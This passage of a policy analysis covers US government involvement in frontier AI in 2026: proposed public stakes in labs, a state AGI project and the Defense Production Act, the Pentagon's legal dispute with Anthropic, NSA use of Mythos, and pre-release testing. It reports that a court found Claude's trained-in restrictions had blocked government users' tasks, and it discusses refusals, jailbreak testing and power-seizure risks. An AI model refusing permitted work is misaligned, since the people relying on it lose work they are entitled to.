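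A shareholding doesn't necessarily bring control. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, but at US Steel it got a "golden share" that lets it veto some corporate decisions. A government worried about who controls a powerful model would value such a veto more than a 10% share of the profits.

Public ownership of the AI labs came under discussion in the summer of 2026. On 5 June, Trump told reporters that making the public a partner in the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, wanted the public to own half of them. Neither idea had a legal mechanism, according to Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

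OpenAI then discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company and wanted other American labs to give the same, according to an early July Financial Times report summarized in Ziady (2026), *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. The shares would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, and would go into a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the plan as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. He also had reason to want the government's goodwill, because officials had just asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to a few approved partners. The plan might need an act of Congress.

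Trump repeatedly raised the idea of federal stakes in technology companies in the autumn without acting on it. When TIME asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 23 November he told CNBC that he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but feared a lawsuit over insider trading. Officials told Semafor on 1 December that he was serious about Nvidia. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objected that the company did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

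Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a financial interest in one of the teams. The comparison fits Nvidia well, because the US government decides which chips the company may sell to China and, as a shareholder, would profit from every sale it allowed. DeHaven expects the Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November elections, to investigate the government's shareholdings from January 2027.

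These deals show that the administration will take a stake in a strategic company when it can offer something in return, such as a grant or a loan. They are weaker evidence that it wants to direct AI research, since Trump and Altman have both talked mainly about giving the public a share of the profits.

### Proposals for a state-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commissioners also proposed multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for goods the project would need. They seem to have imagined private firms doing much of the work, as DuPont did at Hanford in the original Manhattan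 Project.

Congress has not created such a programme. The recommendation assumed that China was also racing to build AGI, which Rendall and colleagues dispute. In its 2025 report, the commission called for a national goal of putting the United States ahead in quantum computing by 2030.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up cannot keep its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no government would leave a technology that could decide a war in the hands of such a company. He expected officials to grasp this quite suddenly as models improved, the way they grasped the danger of Covid in early 2020.

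He thought the companies might more or less voluntarily work for the government, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it. He did not expect the state to confiscate the labs, but he thought a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. Labs already do classified work, so part of this has begun, though no agency has yet tried to merge their research into a single effort.

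Senator Blackburn's draft bill mentions nationalization but would not give anyone the power to take over a company. The mention matches a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, under which the Energy Department would test advanced models and work out options for Congress, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely.

By autumn 2026, nationalization also had supporters who cared little about beating China. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs.

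Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a central project less dangerous, and takes no position on whether one would be wise. She interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance and proposes seven safeguards. The most important is a board of technical experts, to which Congress would give legal authority to approve or refuse the training of each new model. Engineers as well as leaders could call an emergency halt, and the staff who measured risks would be separate from those who managed them. Another division would follow rivals' progress and plan for events such as the theft of the model's weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

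Warnings would have to reach top leaders quickly. She wants technical teams to report at fixed intervals, whenever the computing behind a model grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability listed as dangerous. For urgent cases, she would follow the example of CRITIC, an alert system the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

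All these safeguards depend on leaders who are prepared to stop. A president who had started the project to win a race would be under great pressure to overrule the board or appoint compliant members. In 2024, the researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having one Western project with having several, and were more worried about the concentration of power. With a single project, no competing lab could check what its leaders did with their advantage.

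### What the Defense Production Act allows

A president who wanted such a project quickly would probably turn to the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Four of its seven original titles lapsed in 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), including Title II, which gave the president the power to requisition property. The three remaining titles let a president command, finance and question industry, but not take it over.

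| Title | What the president can do | Possible use in an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| I. Priorities and allocations | Make companies accept defence orders and fill them first; under stricter conditions, ration scarce goods and services | Put the project at the head of the queue for chips, servers and cloud capacity |
| III. Expansion of production | Lend money, guarantee loans, promise to buy output, install equipment | Help to pay for chip plants, power equipment and data centres |
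| VII. General provisions | Collect information from industry; approve agreements between companies that might otherwise break antitrust law | Find out who holds the compute; let labs pool their research |

Presidents use Title III often, lately for critical minerals, and The Conference Board, a business research group, notes that it draws on a special fund that Congress has to fill. Title I needs no such fund, and it is the part that could gather most of the country's AI compute in one place. The process would go roughly like this:

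1. The president, or an official acting for him, decides that the project is necessary for national defence. The act defines this term loosely, and earlier administrations have used the law to speed up deliveries of baby formula.
2. The Pentagon or the Energy Department places rated orders with cloud companies and chipmakers. There are two ratings, DO and DX. Both come before ordinary commercial orders, and DX also comes before DO.
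3. The companies pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so an order for servers also moves the project up the queue for chips and memory. If a company breaks a contract with another customer in order to comply, the act protects it from paying damages.
4. If this does not free enough capacity, the president can start to ration. For goods sold on the civilian market, he must first find that they are scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot meet defence needs in any other way without seriously disrupting normal supply.

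Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such orders could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project, because nobody else would have enough chips. Something similar happens in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. The president uses the act to transfer most of the trailing labs' compute to the leading lab, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

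The act exempts employment contracts, so the government could not use it to draft researchers, and it lets suppliers insist on their regular prices. An order for computing capacity leaves the model's weights with the company that trained it. A government might try to order the model itself, as a service, and the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic during their dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act supports orders on this scale, but notes that experts disagree about whether such orders would work in practice without approval from Congress or the courts.

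The only use of the act on frontier AI so far has been much milder. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the power in Title VII to collect information. Any company that planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to notify the government, explain how it would protect the weights and hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Companies did not need permission to train, and they could choose their own tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on whether the act authorized it.

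The law could also lapse during a long project. Congress must renew most of it every few years, and it lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked the act for those purposes on 22 October, so the powers he needed were evidently still in force.

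Many in Congress want tighter limits on the Defense Production Act. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would, among other changes, restrict its use to buy shares in companies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing industries they favour.

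### Compensation and the Constitution

Outright nationalization would need another legal basis. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and courts usually measure this by market value. For OpenAI alone, that would have meant about $852 billion in March 2026. The government would also have to pay if it took only the weights. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under the amendment, and the weights of a frontier model are among the most valuable secrets a company can have.

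A president cannot simply declare an emergency and act alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War and with a steel strike about to begin, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's authority is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A year later Congress let the Defense Production Act's powers to requisition property lapse, which would give an AI lab's lawyers a useful argument against a takeover today.

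A president can go much further with the support of Congress. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before. An act in 1918 set the owners' compensation, and the government ran the national network for twenty-six months without owning it, returning the lines in 1920. A similar statute could give the state temporary control of data centres and labs in return for a guaranteed payment, and it would be far easier to defend in court than a seizure by decree. From January 2027 Trump would need Democratic votes to pass one.

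### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy today

American GDP in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion. At the peak rate of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service also puts at about 0.4% of GDP, a project today would cost:

0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion a year

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is 5.7 times as much. Amazon later raised its own plan to about $220 billion.

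| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, Senate draft for 2027 | $0.47 billion | 0.0015% |
| AI and quantum office, White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |
| Manhattan or Apollo peak, applied to 2026 GDP | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Four companies' planned investment, 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |

At that rate the four companies would spend the Senate's figure for Genesis in under six hours. The comparison somewhat overstates private spending on AI. The companies' $725 billion covers buildings and equipment worldwide, and much of the capacity serves advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud customers, while Groves spent his whole budget on one weapon. Even so, a government that revived the Manhattan Project at its old size would be a minor investor in the industry it wanted to lead, whereas in 1942 it was practically the only investor.

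A state could concentrate computing power that is otherwise split among competing companies, each of which divides its chips among many customers, products and experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. The estimate assumed that the government would spend on the scale of the great twentieth-century programmes relative to GDP, pool the chips of American companies, and help to find the electricity. If the trend at the time had continued, companies would have reached a run of that size about two years later.

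A rough calculation shows why pooling matters. An H100, the Nvidia chip on which labs trained many of their models in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the run in Epoch's estimate would occupy about 58 million H100s. Newer chips do several times as much work, so fewer would be needed, but the run would still take up a large part of the country's AI capacity. Buying that much on the open market would take years. Priority orders could assemble it faster, but every customer who had been using that capacity would lose it.

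The two-year gain also depends on training compute remaining the main obstacle. If progress depended more on new ideas, a single project might be at a disadvantage because fewer teams would be competing.

### Soft nationalization or a single project

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in 2024 that the US government would reach its goals without a government-run AGI project. They expected soft nationalization instead, with officials gradually tightening control over the labs as national security concerns grew. They listed thirteen groups of measures, including closer monitoring, limits on customers, rules for securing model weights, control over compute allocation and, at the extreme, a requirement that key researchers work for the government. Officials would combine these measures as needed and take ownership of the labs only as a last resort.

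Cheng and Katzke mainly argue that a government can control the uses of AI that matter to national security without owning the company. For example, it could decide who may use a model's hacking abilities while leaving the company free to sell tutoring software. Ownership would add little to that control and bring the legal and practical burdens that Triolo also warns of. Their other reasons against government ownership are the size of the companies, the way Google and Microsoft have built AI into the rest of their business, and the American preference for private competition.

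The last of these reasons is weaker now that a Republican administration owns parts of 41 companies. The others are stronger, because the government would have to pay OpenAI's shareholders far more today than in 2024, and many more businesses would suffer if a takeover interrupted the services they use.

Critics reply that all this treats AI as an ordinary industry. They argue that if the president and Congress came to believe that superintelligence was close and would decide the country's future, they would find the money and change the law, and the result would amount to full nationalization, even if it wasn't called that. History gives this some support, since Wilson took over the railways when they were among the country's largest businesses. But Wilson had a statute authorizing him, and Truman, who also acted during a war, lost in court because he had none, which suggests that an emergency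 removes the legal obstacles only if Congress also recognizes it.

Both sides agree that much depends on how quickly officials become alarmed. Defenders of the gradual view expect this to take two to five years, because most policymakers focus on present security problems and few plan for superintelligence. During that time, the government would try milder measures first. Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 or 2028 leaves much less time for these, and a sudden shock, such as the theft of a leading model's weights, could shorten it further. However, a single government project would also be a more obvious target for a foreign rival.

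## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to use the company's Claude models in military work. Within eight months the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared Anthropic a risk to national security. The government was using its position as a customer to change a frontier lab's terms, and the dispute led to two court rulings on the limits of such pressure.

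### What Anthropic sold and what it held back

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, also had Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national-security customers. The fullest account of the relationship is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, which let it support classified projects. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's in the summer of 2025.

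Anthropic gave the military looser rules than it gave ordinary customers, allowing it to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off.

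In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

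Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That month, American forces used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report summarized in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

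### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

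There is good evidence that he made this second threat. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was at the meeting and described it, and the government did not dispute her account in court. Hegseth never carried out the threat. Lin thought the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies were cutting off access.

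Michael was still negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

### Two laws, two designations

The formal notices rested on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeals court brief. Each statute has its own process for legal challenges, so the company filed two cases on 9 March. Using both statutes gave the department a fallback if it lost on one.

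| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure on sensitive military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Effect | Shuts a supplier out of contracts for national-security systems | Lets the department remove a supplier's products from its systems and its contractors' work for it |
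| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Neither law goes as far as Hegseth's announcement did. Government lawyers admitted this in the San Francisco case, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They told Lin that the section 3252 designation would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for its other customers. A contractor could even use Claude as an ordinary tool to write software for a national-security system, unless the department separately told it not to.

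The 2018 law gives the department more reach, but contractors have to remove Anthropic's products, or certify that they don't use them, only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

Many customers reacted to the announcement before anyone had clarified the law. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to ask what the ban meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin's order suspended the measures before anyone could test the company's estimate.

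### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred the agencies from enforcing Trump's ban or any steps they had taken to carry it out. Her final ruling in August rested mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing people for what they say.

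To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the designation on its own.

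Lin didn't accept this, because Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for about two years while the department cleared it for secret work and praised its models. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the government's records from before the dispute became public. In the four-page memorandum that contained the whole official justification, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

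Michael's memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. By August the government had backed away from that claim, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings users can't inspect. Lin also held that section 3252 deals with adversaries who sabotage a system, that Anthropic was not such an adversary, and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before acting.

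She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she did not order the Pentagon to buy anything. As MeriTalk reported, the department could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Anthropic did worse in the Washington court from the start. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon work while Lin's injunction blocked the other measures.

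On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. The court said these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

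The 2018 law covers the risk that any person might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works. Katsas saw no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but said the test depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law in her case, unlike the 2018 law, required an adversary.

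On the retaliation claim, though, the two courts reached opposite conclusions from much the same facts. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that the company's views on AI regulation played no part. The Pentagon had also failed to give the notice that the 2018 law requires before a designation, but the majority held that this did not change the outcome.

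Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She had criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority has turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). This objection has some merit, since every supplier decides how its product works. A week later, Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal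 question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision and the two sides had not announced a settlement.

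### Who should decide what a model refuses

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know it will work. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being hostile. By Michael's account, Anthropic suggested during one negotiation that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its exclusions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a military planner would see a private company able to influence decisions during a battle. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a democratic version of the argument, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not a supplier who withholds one.

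Michael went further on CNBC on 20 November. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to much of the defence industry. The restrictions in the court record are narrower, because Anthropic was insisting on only two by the time talks collapsed.

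Anthropic says its training and testing show that Claude is not fit to run lethal weapons by itself, and a manufacturer is expected to warn buyers when it knows its product will fail in a particular use. Like other companies, Anthropic can also claim the freedom to decide what it sells. It was open about its terms, it could not interfere with a model it had delivered, and the department had other suppliers. Anthropic has less of a technical argument for excluding surveillance, since Claude might be quite good at it. The company was asking the government to accept a limit on surveillance that Congress had not imposed, which makes the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives more persuasive.

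The majority did not resolve a weakness in the reliability argument. Every frontier model can refuse or misread an instruction, and the government conceded that Claude was no worse than others in this respect. The department tests each model before using it, but testing can't find every refusal, whether the model comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers because it had stated its limits and would not withdraw them. Excluding it removes a supplier that might deliberately restrict a future model, but the department's remaining models can still refuse or misread instructions unpredictably.

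### What the Pentagon bought instead

The Pentagon had other suppliers ready. On the day of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it with models, and Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". By May the Pentagon had agreements with several other companies, including Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks.

Replacing Claude took longer in practice. The military still used it to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks failed, according to CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker cites. In November Michael said the department was no longer using it for war or supply-chain activities, which does not rule out other uses. Meanwhile, other agencies, reportedly including the NSA, were working with Anthropic on Mythos.

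The military uses much of its AI through the Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. Google worked on it but said in 2018, after employees protested, that it would not renew the contract. The project continued, and the software company Palantir built the present system, which combines intelligence from many sources, shows commanders the battlefield and helps them identify targets.

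In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon's leaders ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. Its use has surged since then, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). In June, court filings revealed that Maven had run a government version of Grok, xAI's model, during the Iran war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the system had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. This figure shows the pace of the campaign, but not how much of the work Grok did or how accurate it was.

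Allies are buying the system too. Poland signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million on 27 November, and NATO's operational command already uses Maven, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Poland's defence minister said his country would hold "all the keys" because its armed forces will keep the servers and data. But Palantir still writes the software, so Poland has some of the dependence on a supplier that Hegseth found unacceptable in Anthropic's case.

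Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and AI Office, signed the original agreement with Anthropic and oversees Maven. By November 2026 it had also changed its name, to the Super Intelligence Office, in line with Trump's September order on terminology. Its programmes and contracts continue. The new website names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who runs Maven, which makes it harder for outsiders to see which officials are responsible for the department's operations.

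### What a military customer can control

The Pentagon was a small customer for a frontier lab. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, about 400 times the ceiling of the 2025 agreement. The company did not give way even when threatened with being cut off from every defence contractor, a much more powerful threat than the loss of the contract.

Government purchasing has influenced which products labs offer and on what terms. Anthropic made Claude Gov because national-security agencies wanted models that would help with work the commercial version refuses, and it gave up most of its usage rules when the Pentagon insisted. Since Hegseth's January order, any lab bidding for Pentagon work knows it will have to accept all lawful uses.

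The department had much less influence over how Anthropic trains its models. Making a lasting change to a delivered model's behaviour requires training a replacement, which the lab does on its own computers and by its own methods. A customer can test the new model and reject it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may give the Pentagon slightly more influence over training, because it allows the department to treat restrictions built in at that stage as a security risk. A lab that depends on defence sales would then have a reason to build in fewer restrictions.

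Excluding a supplier works best as pressure when the buyer can easily go elsewhere. If one lab had a model clearly ahead of all others, excluding it would hurt the armed forces more than the lab, and officials would have to choose between accepting its terms and compelling it to work for them. Hegseth raised the possibility of compulsion in February, when he had several other suppliers to choose from.

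## American intelligence agencies and the Mythos and Fable models

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's most capable model, Claude Mythos, while the Pentagon was trying to exclude the company. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, so it had an obvious interest in a model that Anthropic claims finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

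Besides using a frontier lab's models, an intelligence service can test them, help decide who else may have them, and protect them from foreign spies. American officials took on all of these roles in 2026, though not always through the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department did much of the testing. It also took the year's most drastic step, issuing an order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 three days after launch.

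### The NSA as a user

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, to about 40 organizations under Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to find software flaws before attackers do. That spring Axios, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the NSA was using the model, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, adapting Mythos to particular tasks and guiding staff who used it.

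According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, it is unclear whether the engineers were helping with live operations, or whether the NSA had used Mythos in any real attack. One person close to the arrangement told the Financial Times that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. Some headlines presented this comment about what Mythos could do as an actual campaign against both countries. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

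The evidence for defensive use is slightly better. A US official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). By July, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, was also using Mythos to scan government code, according to unnamed sources in *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (The News International, 2026).

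Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon's ban applied to the NSA. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes the agency as exempt. But on 23 June DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that some of its offices had lost access to the newest version. Both may be right if the exemption covered only certain offices or contracts. Anthropic had also shut off Mythos 5 for all its customers that month because of the Commerce Department's order, which makes it harder to tell why those offices lost access.

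The arrangement did not require Anthropic to give up the two restrictions it was defending against the Pentagon, because its military terms already allowed the kind of work the NSA does.

### Testing before release

The government's main testing body for commercial models is a civilian agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

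Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can learn what a model would do for an attacker who got past them. Specialists from other agencies take part in the testing. The agreements allow tests in classified facilities but do not give CAISI a veto over a release.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. He had been expected to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, but the White House postponed the signing at the last moment, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted a limit of 14. The signed order set the limit at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

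The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a procedure in four steps:

1. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
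3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as power companies and banks can use the model to repair their systems early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, not biological engineering or AI research by AI, both of which Triolo listed as thresholds that might push Washington into tighter control.

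The order rules out a mandatory licence or permit only under its section on frontier models. Another clause preserves each department's existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model under export-control law, and it did so ten days later.

The law firm Ropes & Gray thought it significant that Trump had put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models his order covers. Its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the criteria are classified, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. A foreign company would also have to give its model to American intelligence, which its own government might not like.

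### How Fable 5 went off the market

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and block them. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped it attack these safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

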